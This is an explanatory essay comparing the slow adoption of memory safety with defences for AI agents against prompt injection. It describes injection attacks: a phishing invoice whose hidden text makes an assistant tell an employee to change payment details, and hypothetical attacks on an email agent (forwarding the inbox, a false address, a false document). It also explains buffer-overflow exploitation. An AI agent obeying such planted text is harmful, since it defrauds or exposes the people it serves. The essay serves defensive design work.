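# Why safer software architectures are adopted late, from memory safety to AI agents

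## Memory errors, prompt injection and two kinds of defence

In software security, a safer design can exist for decades before most products use it. Memory safety is a well-documented case. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not, for example past the end of the space it reserved for a piece of data, or after it has released that space. Some programming languages rule out such errors, but operating systems, browsers and other systems software still rely heavily on C and C++, which leave the checking to the programmer. The makers of this software have mostly added partial defences that make the errors harder to exploit. Developers of AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or payment systems, now face a similar choice. They can try to make an agent less likely to do harm, or they can set fixed limits on what it can do.

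Memory errors, the older problem, accounted for 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018, according to a Microsoft finding cited in *Software Memory Safety* (2023) by the US National Security Agency (NSA). *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (Watson and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at about two-thirds of critical vulnerabilities in every major system of this kind, and says it has stayed there for more than twenty years.

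### How a memory error gives an attacker control

Consider a login program in C that sets aside 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user name. The next byte holds a variable named isAdmin, in which zero means an ordinary user and any other value means an administrator. The program copies in the name without checking its length, so the last character of a 17-character name overwrites isAdmin, and the program treats the user as an administrator. This error is called a buffer overflow. Here it lets an attacker gain administrator access by changing one piece of data, without running any code of their own. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks and defences by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, uses a variable of the same name to make that point.

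A longer name can do more damage. When a program calls a function, it stores the address of the instruction to return to afterwards. This return address is kept near the function's buffers on the stack, a region of memory for work in progress. An overflow that reaches the return address lets the attacker replace it. In the classic attack, the "name" contains machine code and the new address points to that code, so when the function ends, the processor runs it with all the program's permissions. Programmers call this smashing the stack, and the best-known account of it is Aleph One's 1996 article *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*.

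Other memory errors depend on timing. A program may free a block of memory, keep its address, and use that address after the block has been reused for other data. If the attacker supplied the new data, the program treats the attacker's values as its own. Errors of either sort can also disclose memory to the attacker, which matters because several defences depend on secrets held there.

### Mitigating the error or removing it

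An exploit mitigation leaves the memory error in place and makes it harder to exploit. Four are common:

- A stack canary is a random value that sits between the buffers and the return address, and the program checks it before the function returns, so that it can detect an overflow that has run through it.
- Non-executable data is a setting under which the processor will not run instructions from memory that holds data, so machine code inside a user name never runs.
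- Address randomisation moves a program's code and data to unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker does not know which address to write.
- Control-flow integrity checks a jump whose destination comes from memory against the destinations that the program's own code allows.

A memory-safe language, such as Java, Go or Rust, rules out memory errors except in code that the programmer has marked as unsafe. Some of the checks run when the developer compiles the program, and others while the program runs. Had the login program been written in Java, the attempt to write a seventeenth byte would have failed with an error, and isAdmin would have kept its value. Code marked as unsafe can still contain memory errors, but the NSA observes that reviewers can use the marking to see where to look. Programs in these languages can also call libraries written in C, and Watson and colleagues point out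 that the software that runs Java, JavaScript and Python programs is often written in C and C++.

These defences give different kinds of assurance. A deterministic defence applies a stated rule and gives the same result every time. A probabilistic defence fails some share of the time, usually because it depends on chance or on a secret that an attacker can guess or steal. Szekeres and colleagues express the difference as the probability that an attack succeeds, which is always greater than zero under a probabilistic defence and greater than or equal to zero under a deterministic one. A deterministic defence can therefore rule out an attack completely, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

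| Defence | Kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | Probabilistic | Writes that skip over the canary; leaks of its value |
| Address randomisation | Probabilistic | Leaks of current addresses; guessing, where the possible addresses are few |
| Non-executable data | Deterministic | Reuse of code already in the program |
| Control-flow integrity | Deterministic | Jumps to a wrong but permitted destination; changes to data such as isAdmin |
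| Memory-safe language | Deterministic | Unsafe code; libraries in C or C++ |

The canary is a borderline entry. Szekeres and colleagues discuss it as a weak form of control-flow integrity, but it works only while its random value stays secret, and Watson and colleagues call defences that rely on secrets probabilistic.

Making data non-executable is a deterministic defence that is reliable but incomplete. Where the setting applies, it stops every attempt to run code from a data area. Attackers responded with return-oriented programming, in which they overwrite the return address so that the processor runs short fragments of the program's existing instructions in an order that does what they want. The defence does not stop this because the fragments are legitimate code. Attackers do need to know where the fragments are, which address randomisation is meant to conceal, but a leak of memory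 contents reveals the locations. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits that got past both defences in this way, using flaws catalogued in 2011 and 2012 in targets that include Firefox, Internet Explorer and Adobe Flash.

### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as send email, run code or move money. The software around the model gives it one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to open the inbox. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and this repeats until the model finishes the task. The emails, web pages and documents that the agent reads therefore end up in the same text as its instructions.

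Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. Researchers call this form indirect, to distinguish it from attacks that a user types in. Microsoft (2025) lists it among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that outsiders report to it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) relays an example from the security company Barracuda, in which an invoice email carried hidden text. The text instructed the recipient's AI assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary of the message, telling the employee to change the supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then wire money to the attacker. Senders hide such text with invisible styling, zero-width characters and other tricks, so the employee is unlikely to notice it.

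In Barracuda's example, a person still had to make the payment. An agent with access to the payment system could follow the same hidden text and change the details itself. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, who work for a vendor of agent-security tools, therefore treats prompt injection in agents as a problem of authorisation. It focuses on which actions the system permits after the model has read something hostile.

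In both the overflowing user name and the hidden invoice text, the attacker supplies data that end up controlling the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C accepts the resemblance but warns against relying on it. A processor can treat one region of memory as data and another as code. Web developers learned to stop SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form field, by having the database fix the structure of a query before it accepts the user's input. A language model has no equivalent boundary. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it, regardless of who wrote them. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a fix as complete as the one for databases. If so, nothing inside the model can play the role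 of a memory-safe language, and developers who want a firm boundary have to build it outside the model.

### Guardrails and isolation

A guardrail is a defence that makes a harmful action less likely by training the model or by having another model screen text or actions. Developers can train a model to rank their instructions above anything it finds in a web page. A system called StruQ goes further by putting instructions and data into separate channels and fine-tuning the model to obey only the instruction channel. Microsoft's Prompt Shields screens text with a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Prompt wording can also reduce the risk. Microsoft's Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for example with a special character between every word, and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

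All of these are probabilistic, because each depends on a model correctly judging text that an attacker wrote. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) cites reported results in which Spotlighting cut the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, from above 50% to below 2% on GPT-family models. That test used a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can keep rewording the text.

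Isolation uses ordinary software outside the model to enforce fixed limits on what an agent can do, in case the model is fooled. Its three kinds differ in what the software checks, and the invoice email illustrates the differences.

Containment isolates an agent by restricting the environment it runs in. This is a sandbox (a restricted area of a computer) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer), often with limits on which network addresses the agent can reach. If the agent that reads invoices has no connection to the payment system, the hidden text cannot change a supplier's details. Any connections that remain can still be misused. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected prompt can still make the agent send out confidential data in a plausible message.

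A policy gate is a form of isolation in which code checks each tool call against a written policy before the call runs. The policy might let the agent pay existing suppliers but never edit their bank details. Progent, one such system, checks the name and arguments of every call against symbolic rules, but a language model writes and updates those rules for each task. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that turns an organisation's written policy into rules, verifies them before they take effect, and uses no model while the agent works.

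Data-flow isolation tracks where data came from, so that untrusted data cannot determine or redirect an agent's actions. Here the software would label the bank details in the email as untrusted and keep the label attached as the agent copies them. The payment tool would then reject the change because the details came from the email, even if it would accept the same change from the user. CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES work on this principle.

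Like non-executable data, isolation is deterministic, but it guarantees only what its rule covers. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about policy gates and data-flow systems, whose guarantees depend on someone specifying what the agent may do. If a gate's policy omits bank details, the gate will allow the fraudulent change every time. Requests for human approval don't fit neatly into either category. Software can require approval before every payment, but the person who gives it can be deceived or tired of being asked.

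The comparison with memory safety is also inexact. Like a memory-safe language, isolation enforces a fixed rule rather than just making harm less likely. But it doesn't fix the underlying flaw, since the hidden text may still mislead the model. Microsoft compares its own measures for limiting the damage from a successful injection, some of which are deterministic, to exploit mitigations such as canaries and address randomisation. Isolation is more like software compartmentalisation, which confines a program that an attacker has already taken over. Watson and colleagues count compartmentalisation among the strong memory-safety technologies, alongside safe languages, when the confinement is deterministic.

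### Four views on when isolation will take over

Two explanations for the slow adoption of memory safety can help forecast when isolation will displace guardrails as the main defence for AI agents. Watson and colleagues blame incentives, because vendors would pay for the move to safer designs while their customers and the wider public bear most of the losses from attacks. Szekeres and colleagues found that the stronger defences slowed programs down or broke compatibility with existing code, which suggests that these drawbacks delayed adoption. The explanations can both be true, but they point to different remedies. Liability law would help most if the main obstacle is vendors' incentives, while faster and more compatible designs would help most if it is the drawbacks of the defences.

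The other two views concern what developers should do about agents today. David C wants isolation now. He advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model, and adds that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The other view puts guardrails first and treats isolation as one layer among several. Microsoft's published practice is close to this, though the company says it prefers deterministic defences where they are available. It advises developers to expect some injections to succeed and to combine both kinds of defence. David C also recommends guardrails to make attacks harder, so the two views differ mostly on which defence has to work when the other fails.

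## Two explanations of why safer designs arrive late

Memory safety may have spread slowly because vendors had weak incentives or because the defences had drawbacks. Both explanations have serious defenders, and they lead to different expectations about when a safer design will spread.

### Market failure

A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers each act sensibly but leave society worse off. Ross Anderson applied this idea to computer security in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. He argued that perverse incentives were at least as much to blame for insecurity as inadequate technical measures, contrary to the common view that better technical measures would solve the problem.

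One such incentive is the reward for reaching the market early. Anderson and Tyler Moore explain it in a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, it often becomes more useful as more people use it, and customers find it hard to switch. Many software markets therefore end up with a dominant firm, and companies race to become it. To win, they need other developers to write applications for their platform, and security makes those developers' work harder. Anderson and Moore conclude that "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is often a rational policy. It is a poor policy for memory safety, though, because a product's programming language is one of the hardest things to change later.

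Watson and colleagues extend the argument to memory safety. Moving to a safer design immediately disrupts a vendor's existing software and takes engineers away from building features. The vendor may also fall behind competitors that don't switch. The losses from memory errors come later and fall mostly on other people, such as customers who pay ransoms or lose private data. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality, and pollution is the standard example. Vendors also face little liability for the damage.

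Buyers could correct the problem by paying more for safe products, but only if they could recognise them. A hospital that wanted memory-safe infusion pumps would struggle to write that requirement into a contract, and even more to check that the supplier had met it. Watson and colleagues find no widely adopted, vendor-neutral way to request or verify even common mitigations such as stack canaries. Vendors also can't easily judge how much extra protection a more expensive defence provides. The 2025 article therefore calls for standards, and argues that procurement rules, insurance and liability law all need an agreed definition of memory safety to refer to.

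A large industry sells separate protection to customers who can't buy a safe product. Watson and colleagues compare this industry to the makers of add-on kits for badly designed cars before safety regulation. Security add-ons bring their own complexity and risks. One of the article's examples of widespread damage from a memory error is the outage of July 2024, which followed a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a seller of security products.

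A sceptic could argue that customers who spend heavily on add-on security do want security, and may simply be buying it in its cheapest form. Watson and colleagues treat the add-on industry as a symptom of the failure, but they don't compare its cost with what safer products would have cost. They write that slow adoption "may reflect a potential market failure" and leave the detailed economic analysis to others.

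### CHERI and the problem of who goes first

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a processor design, shows that a safer architecture can still be hard to adopt even when nobody has to rewrite much code. In CHERI, every pointer, or stored memory address, carries the limits of the memory it may reach. On a CHERI processor, the login program would halt when the user name ran past the end of its buffer. Its developers would have to change little or none of their C code, but their customers would need new chips.

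*Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), a study of CHERI's prospects in defence, describes a deadlock in which software companies want to know that the move will repay its cost and hardware companies want to know that a market exists. The UK government tried to break this deadlock with a programme called Digital Security by Design, which began in 2019 with £70 million of public money and an expected £117 million or more from industry. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) says the programme targeted a "critical market failure". A later procurement notice on Find a Tender (2025), the government's contracts site, calls the technology commercially viable but says the private sector still underinvests in it. The CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology, reports in its *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) that adoption is growing but remains concentrated in evaluation,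 prototypes and early pilots.

These statements are weak evidence that the market has failed, because a government that funds a technology has to justify the spending, and "market failure" is the usual justification. CHERI also has drawbacks. Watson and colleagues note that its wider pointers take up memory, that it needs extra space on the chip, and that guarding against the reuse of freed memory adds overhead. Chip makers who doubt that customers will pay for CHERI may be right.

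Several people who make the market-failure argument also build the technologies they recommend. In a post about the article, Watson refers to "our work on CHERI", and 11 of the 22 authors of the extended version also wrote a 2024 paper on CHERI. Other authors work at Google, Microsoft and Arm, which supported the research. These interests give them a reason to blame late adoption on too little demand, when a neutral observer might conclude that the product isn't ready. However, Google and Microsoft also maintain a great deal of C and C++, and their employees are criticising an industry that includes their employers.

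People with less to gain from CHERI or Rust also support the argument. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF (2023), has more than 100 members, including some of the largest technology companies. In reply to a US government consultation, it said that open-source software suffers from a market failure, because every company benefits when another one pays for maintenance. The White House's *Summary of the 2023 Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security* (2024) reports that several respondents to the consultation doubted that private companies would translate old code into safe languages without some incentive. Another respondent, the company Tidelift, reported that more than half of open-source maintainers call themselves unpaid hobbyists. A volunteer who makes a widely used library safe receives almost none of the benefit.

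### Waiting for defences that worked in practice

The other explanation is that vendors had good reasons to wait. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues surveyed three decades of research and found that most proposed defences had never reached production, for one or more of four reasons. These defences slowed programs down too much for the protection they gave, were incompatible with features in use, protected programs only partially, or needed changes to source code or compilers that the public could not obtain.

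The survey derives conditions for wide adoption from this record. A defence has to stop a useful range of attacks without raising false alarms, since customers will not accept a product that crashes when nothing is wrong. It also has to cause little slowdown. Defences that slowed programs by more than about 10% rarely came into wide use, and some in the industry put the limit at 5%, as did the rules of a Microsoft contest for new defences. Memory use matters less, though some defences double it.

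The remaining conditions concern compatibility. Developers should not have to edit their source code by hand. A protected program should still work with libraries that lack the protection. The defence should also be able to process each library separately, because modern operating systems share libraries among many programs.

The table gives some of the slowdowns the survey collected. The developers of each defence mostly measured their own work, on different machines and with different test programs, so the figures are rough.

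| Defence | Average slowdown | Maximum slowdown | In use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable data | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation, as deployed | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack canary | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack (keeps a second copy of return addresses) | 5% | 12% | No |
| Full address randomisation, 32-bit (also moves the main program) | 10% | 26% | No |
| Write Integrity Testing, or WIT (limits which objects each instruction may overwrite) | 10% | 25% | No |
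| Control-flow integrity, original version | 16% | 45% | No |
| SoftBound (checks the limits of every pointer) | 67% | 150% | No |
| SoftBound with CETS (also catches use of freed memory) | 116% | 300% | No |

The defences in use barely slow programs down. SoftBound with CETS would have given C programs complete memory safety, but the average program would have taken more than twice as long to run. Address randomisation offers the clearest comparison, because vendors adopted only part of it. Most Linux distributions randomised the location of libraries, which caused no measurable slowdown, but left the main program at a fixed address because moving it slowed 32-bit programs by about 10%.

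Szekeres and colleagues consider the overheads of WIT and control-flow integrity fairly low, and attribute their absence from products to compatibility problems instead. WIT, for example, has to work out in advance which objects each pointer might legitimately reach. This requires analyzing the whole program, including libraries that the developer may not control. Libraries also cause problems for SoftBound, which records each pointer's limits separately from the pointer. If an unprotected library changes a pointer without updating the record, SoftBound can stop the program even though no memory error has occurred.

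This evidence counts only partly against market failure. The 10% limit reflects what vendors would accept, and a vendor that had to pay for breaches might have accepted more. Szekeres and colleagues write of a "performance threshold people impose on security" and hope that research can raise it. The compatibility failures are harder to blame on incentives. Even a vendor that paid for every breach would have no use for a defence that stopped correct programs from working, though it might have worked harder to persuade library makers to adopt the same defence, which would have removed some of the incompatibility.

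### Safe languages and the cost of rewriting

Languages such as Java, Go and Python provide most of their memory safety through run-time checks and garbage collection. Garbage collection automatically frees memory that a program no longer needs, so programmers don't free it themselves and can't free it too early. It uses extra time and memory, and it can interrupt a program at awkward moments. Even so, Watson and colleagues note that developers have used garbage-collected languages widely for decades in applications that could tolerate the overhead.

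Vendors with the usual weak incentives therefore did adopt memory safety where it was practical. This is probably the best evidence for the view that waiting was reasonable. But developers also like memory-safe languages for their convenience, so their adoption doesn't show that anyone was paying for security, only that a safe design can spread without a market for security when it has other advantages.

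Developers of operating systems, browsers and other performance-critical software did not have that option. Watson and colleagues say that developers of low-level software had no memory-safe language until Rust became viable around 2015. Rust avoids garbage collection by having the compiler check how the program uses memory, which adds little or no run-time overhead. Watson and colleagues' claim is slightly exaggerated, since researchers published Cyclone, a safe dialect of C, in 2002, and the article itself lists SPARK, a checkable subset of the language Ada. But Szekeres and colleagues judged Cyclone impractical for large programs because programmers had to annotate their source code and its pointer format was incompatible with existing libraries.

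This history limits the market-failure argument. Weak incentives can explain why vendors of low-level software didn't switch after Rust matured, but before then they had little to switch to. Weak demand for safety is also a plausible reason that a language like Rust took so long to appear, but this is hard to test.

The existing code is a separate obstacle. The world runs on several billion lines of C and C++, and Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that rewriting one billion lines would cost about $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. They take the figure from a 2024 presentation by Dan Wallach of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026) attributes it only to "one industry estimate", so both citations rest on a single estimate of uncertain origin. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, rewriting all the code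 would still cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Rewriting old C programs in a safer language may become easier. Wallach runs TRACTOR, a DARPA programme in which six teams have been working since June 2025 to translate C into Rust automatically. In one demonstration, Google's Gemini correctly translated a short password checker and removed an overflow much like the one in the login program. Wallach thinks it is harder to show that a translated program behaves like the original, because old software often lacks good tests and its exact behaviour may be its only specification.

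Cheap translation would strengthen the case for having waited, since a company that paid programmers to rewrite its code in 2020 would have overpaid. Watson and colleagues worry that a vendor can always expect next year's tools to be better, and so could defer the work indefinitely while attackers exploit the old code.

The estimate also leaves out new code, which a company can write in a safe language without changing its old C, as Google's Android team did with good results. New components must work with the old ones, and not every company has Google's engineers. Still, the cost of rewriting all the old code is a weak reason not to consider rewriting some of it.

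### Hardening the code that already exists

Some specialists argue that vendors can get most of the benefit without changing languages. Erlingsson (2025), in *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety*, accepts that the foundations of server software need rewriting, but expects this to take a decade or more. In the meantime the aim is to stop most remote code execution, in which an attacker takes complete control of a program over a network. Erlingsson proposes four mechanisms that large vendors already use:

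- Stack integrity moves variables that a program reaches through pointers off the stack and into a separate region. In the login program, the buffer would move while isAdmin and the return address stayed behind, so a long user name could reach neither.
- Control-flow integrity allows a call through a stored address to reach only the start of a function of the type that the source code expects.
- Heap integrity divides the memory for longer-lived data into many regions and gives each kind of object its own. An attacker then has little control over which objects sit next to each other, or over what replaces an object after the program frees it.
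- Pointer integrity scrambles stored addresses with secret values, so that an attacker who overwrites one can't predict where it will lead.

Together these mechanisms restrict an attacker to sequences of function calls that the program's own code allows, but they do not fix the memory errors. For example, if a program kept the user name and isAdmin in a single heap object, overflowing the user name could still overwrite isAdmin. Erlingsson also warns about programs that contain an interpreter, such as a browser's JavaScript engine, because an attacker who corrupts the interpreter's input may be able to make it do almost anything.

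The main evidence comes from Apple, which has deployed defences of this kind since 2019. Erlingsson reports that remote code execution attacks on Apple's client software have since become much less common and that their market price has risen sharply. This evidence is encouraging but indirect. Apple's version uses special processor features, while the proposal is for software that runs on ordinary hardware, and Erlingsson credits the defences with only part of the improvement.

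Watson and colleagues are less hopeful about mitigations. They argue that defences that are incomplete or rely on secrets have only prolonged an arms race, and cite a rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities that has stayed roughly constant for two decades. Mitigations aren't meant to reduce the number of errors, so that rate is the wrong way to judge them. A better argument is that attackers have got past one mitigation after another. Erlingsson would reply that vendors have seldom used all four mechanisms together.

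The limited use of these mechanisms is hard to reconcile with the view that waiting was reasonable. Erlingsson describes them as low-overhead, compatible with existing code and proven at scale, but says their use is "the exception, not the rule". Erlingsson attributes this to a shortage of expertise and investment, and asks compiler makers to let developers turn on the whole set with a single option. If developers then use it, the obstacle was inconvenience; if not, incentives become the more likely explanation.

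### The industry's case for choosing by risk

In 2023, software and security companies had a chance to tell the US government why they were reluctant to adopt safer designs. In the 107 submissions covered by the White House summary, respondents broadly supported memory-safe languages and agreed that new projects could adopt them far more easily than old ones. Most wanted adoption to be voluntary, although several favoured government mandates. Some warned that translating old code would use scarce resources and probably introduce errors.

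The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, made the most direct case against compulsory rewriting in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *open source software security should focus on adoption of memory safe programming*. The group prefers safe languages for new projects, but argues that forcing companies to rewrite existing products could do more harm than good, especially at first. It wants companies to weigh downtime and performance against the reduction in risk. For some products, it says, measures such as multifactor authentication and encryption would improve security more than a new language.

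OpenSSF reached a similar conclusion with more technical detail. Some processors lack the tools to compile a safe language, and owners of industrial equipment may struggle to install any new software. Rewriting code can also introduce new vulnerabilities as well as remove old ones. OpenSSF advises rewriting the riskiest components of the most important software and leaving much of the rest as it is.

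This is good advice for allocating a fixed budget. A parser that reads files from strangers should get attention before a tool that only its author runs. But vendors that choose by risk tend to count the risks they bear themselves. If most of the harm falls on customers, a vendor can assess risk carefully and still do too little. The Coalition also asked for legal protection for existing unsafe code, which would give vendors even less reason to count their customers' losses. OpenSSF's position is more balanced, since it calls for public money and other incentives to support work that the market underfunds.

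### Where the predictions differ

The two explanations overlap, because the costs a vendor will accept depend partly on who pays for breaches. We can still tell them apart by looking at cases where one condition changes and the others stay roughly the same.

If cost and incompatibility were the obstacles, vendors would probably adopt a defence soon after engineers solved them. If incentives were the obstacle, many vendors would probably ignore even a cheap defence until a compiler or operating system enabled it by default. Watson and colleagues observe that address randomisation is widespread, while hardware protection for pointers is much less common outside a few leading companies. This suggests an incentive problem, but the hardware protection is also newer and needs suitable processors, so the comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right.

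Another test of the two explanations is who adopts safer designs first. If market failure is the cause, organisations that run their own software, and so bear their own losses, will accept slowdowns that ordinary vendors refuse. If the cost explanation is right, adoption will depend on the amount of old code and the speed a product needs, whoever bears the losses. Google has turned on bounds checks in the C++ standard library across its services, but these slow programs by less than 1%, so they would be attractive under either explanation. A defence that slowed programs by 20% would be a better test.

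The two explanations also lead to different predictions about how vendors would respond to a major attack. If market failure is the cause, an attack would speed adoption if customers left or vendors had to pay for it, and otherwise it would change little. If the defences themselves are the problem, vendors would release a burst of mitigations and patches, and would change the design only where a usable alternative already existed.

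Liability and procurement rules should have the clearest effect if the cause is market failure, because they can change who pays without changing the technology. If vendors have been waiting for better tools, strict rules would mainly produce exemptions, delays and bad rewrites. Watson and colleagues also warn that premature mandates could discredit the whole effort, and their own timeline for near-universal memory safety runs to 2047.

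For AI agents, the most useful test of the two explanations is whether developers isolate agents when doing so barely reduces their usefulness. An agent that only summarises email, for example, can lose its access to the payment system and remain just as useful. If isolation is delayed because it makes agents less useful, we should expect developers to restrict agents like this one first, and more capable agents as the tools improve. If incentives are to blame, even the email agent will often keep permissions it doesn't need, because removing them takes work and someone else loses the money when an attack succeeds.

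## The case for isolating AI agents by design

An agent that only summarises email is easy to restrict, but one that sends documents to people is harder because it needs the same permission that an attacker wants to misuse. Much of the research on isolation concerns such agents. Advocates of isolation expect the model to sometimes follow an attacker's text, and they design the surrounding software so that little harm results.

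### Why the limits belong outside the model

Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who produced the right tones could operate the network. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) uses this history to present buffer overflows, SQL injection and prompt injection as one problem, mixing data with commands.

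A language model has no such separation between commands and data. SQL's grammar lets a database tell the two apart, but Narisetty and colleagues explain that ordinary language has no grammar that marks one sentence as an order and the next as information. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The same article cites measurements in which current models failed to keep instructions and data usefully apart, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably fixed this.

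David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using permissions that the person lacks. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

Even a very good filter doesn't remove the need for isolation. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison argues that detecting 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the 1% that get through. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn this argument into a design principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must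 be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

### Sending Bob a document

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send Bob the document he asked for in his last email." The agent has to find the email, work out which document Bob wants and where to send it, fetch the document and send it. Bob's email contains a message forwarded from a stranger, who has hidden some text in it. The stranger could try any of these attacks:

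- An extra action: the text instructs the agent to forward the user's whole inbox to the stranger.
- A false address: the text says that Bob has a new email address, which belongs to the stranger.
- A false document: the text says that Bob needs the company's payroll file.

An ordinary agent could fall for all of them. The designs below differ in which of the attacks they stop.

### The dual-model pattern

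Willison (2023), the developer who named prompt injection, proposed the earliest of these designs in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It divides the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them and stores the results under names such as $VAR1.

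In Bob's case, the privileged model requests his last email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then has the quarantined model find the document's title and Bob's address in $VAR1. The controller stores these as $VAR2 and $VAR3 and confirms to the privileged model only that they exist. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the document named in $VAR2 and send it to $VAR3, and the controller fills in the real values as it does so.

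This stops the extra action because the hidden text reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. But the quarantined model can still give a wrong answer. If it returns the stranger's address, the controller will send the document there, and the privileged model can't catch the error because it never sees the address. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw. The false document exploits the same flaw, although the payroll file would go to Bob instead of the stranger.

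Willison already called the proposal "pretty bad" in the original post. He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and warned that one mistake that leaked untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. He allowed one exception to the rule that the privileged model must not see the quarantined model's answers. If the answer has to be one of a fixed set of categories, ordinary software can check it before passing it on. Later designs use this exception heavily.

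### CaMeL: a program written before the email is opened

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Google DeepMind introduced it in a 2025 paper called *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In Willison's account, the privileged model acts as a planner. It sees only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted version of Python, a language that models already write well. For Bob's task, the program might look like this illustration, adapted from a similar example of Willison's:

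```
email    = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
title    = query_quarantined_llm("Which document does Bob want?", email)
address  = query_quarantined_llm("What is Bob's address?", email,
                                 output_schema=EmailStr)
document = get_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner finishes writing the program before any software opens the email, so nothing in the email can add a line that forwards the inbox. A custom interpreter then runs the program one step at a time.

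When the interpreter reaches the second and third lines, it gives the email to the quarantined model, which extracts the title and the address. The last argument of the third line requires an answer in the form of an email address, which rules out a paragraph of instructions but not the stranger's address.

CaMeL deals with the false address by attaching tags, called capabilities, to every value. A tag can record the value's source and who may read it. The interpreter derived the address from the email, so it treats the address as untrusted too. Before it runs the last line, it checks the tags against a policy. In Willison's example, the agent may always fetch an email but may send one only to a trusted recipient. If the address is already trusted under the user's policy, the email goes out. The stranger's address is unknown, so the interpreter can stop and ask the user.

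If each document is tagged with its permitted readers, a policy can block the agent from sending Bob the payroll file when he isn't allowed to read it. The hidden text could still make the agent send Bob a wrong document that he is allowed to see, but this would usually be only a nuisance.

Dividing the work this way also helps protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's computer could read the user's email while a large commercial model does the planning. The company that runs the large model would never see the email.

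The CaMeL paper says that CaMeL has not solved prompt injection, partly because someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Narisetty and colleagues add that CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels in their own system, through which information escapes without the program sending it anywhere. For example, a program might fail partway only if a private value is above a certain number. An outsider who notices that an expected email never arrived would learn something about that value.

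### FIDES: labels that combine

CaMeL plans everything in advance, which is awkward when the next step depends on the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, whose planner chooses one tool call at a time. The planner can read trusted results directly. If a result would make the planner's context less trustworthy, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can have a quarantined model examine the variable or open it itself, but opening it makes the planner's own context untrusted.

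Each piece of data has a label (*i*, *R*), where *i* is its integrity, either trusted or untrusted, and *R* is the set of people who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, it joins their labels:

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

When FIDES combines two inputs, the result is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. FIDES can also express integrity as the set of people who might have written the data. The joined label then contains everyone in either set, because any of them could have influenced the result.

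The table applies this rule to Bob's task, with invented readers. It treats an email's sender and recipients as its readers, as the researchers do.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's email | Untrusted | User, Bob |
| Title and address extracted from the email | Untrusted | User, Bob |
| The right document, as stored | Trusted | User, Bob, Alice |
| The right document, fetched by that title | Untrusted | User, Bob |
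| The payroll file, as stored | Trusted | User, Carol |
| The payroll file, fetched by that title | Untrusted | User |

A document becomes untrusted when untrusted text determines which document the tool returns. Alice loses permission to read the document because she was not a recipient of Bob's email, and sending her the document would reveal something about what the email said. If the agent fetches the payroll file this way, only the user may read it, so a policy that checks readers will block the agent from sending it to Bob.

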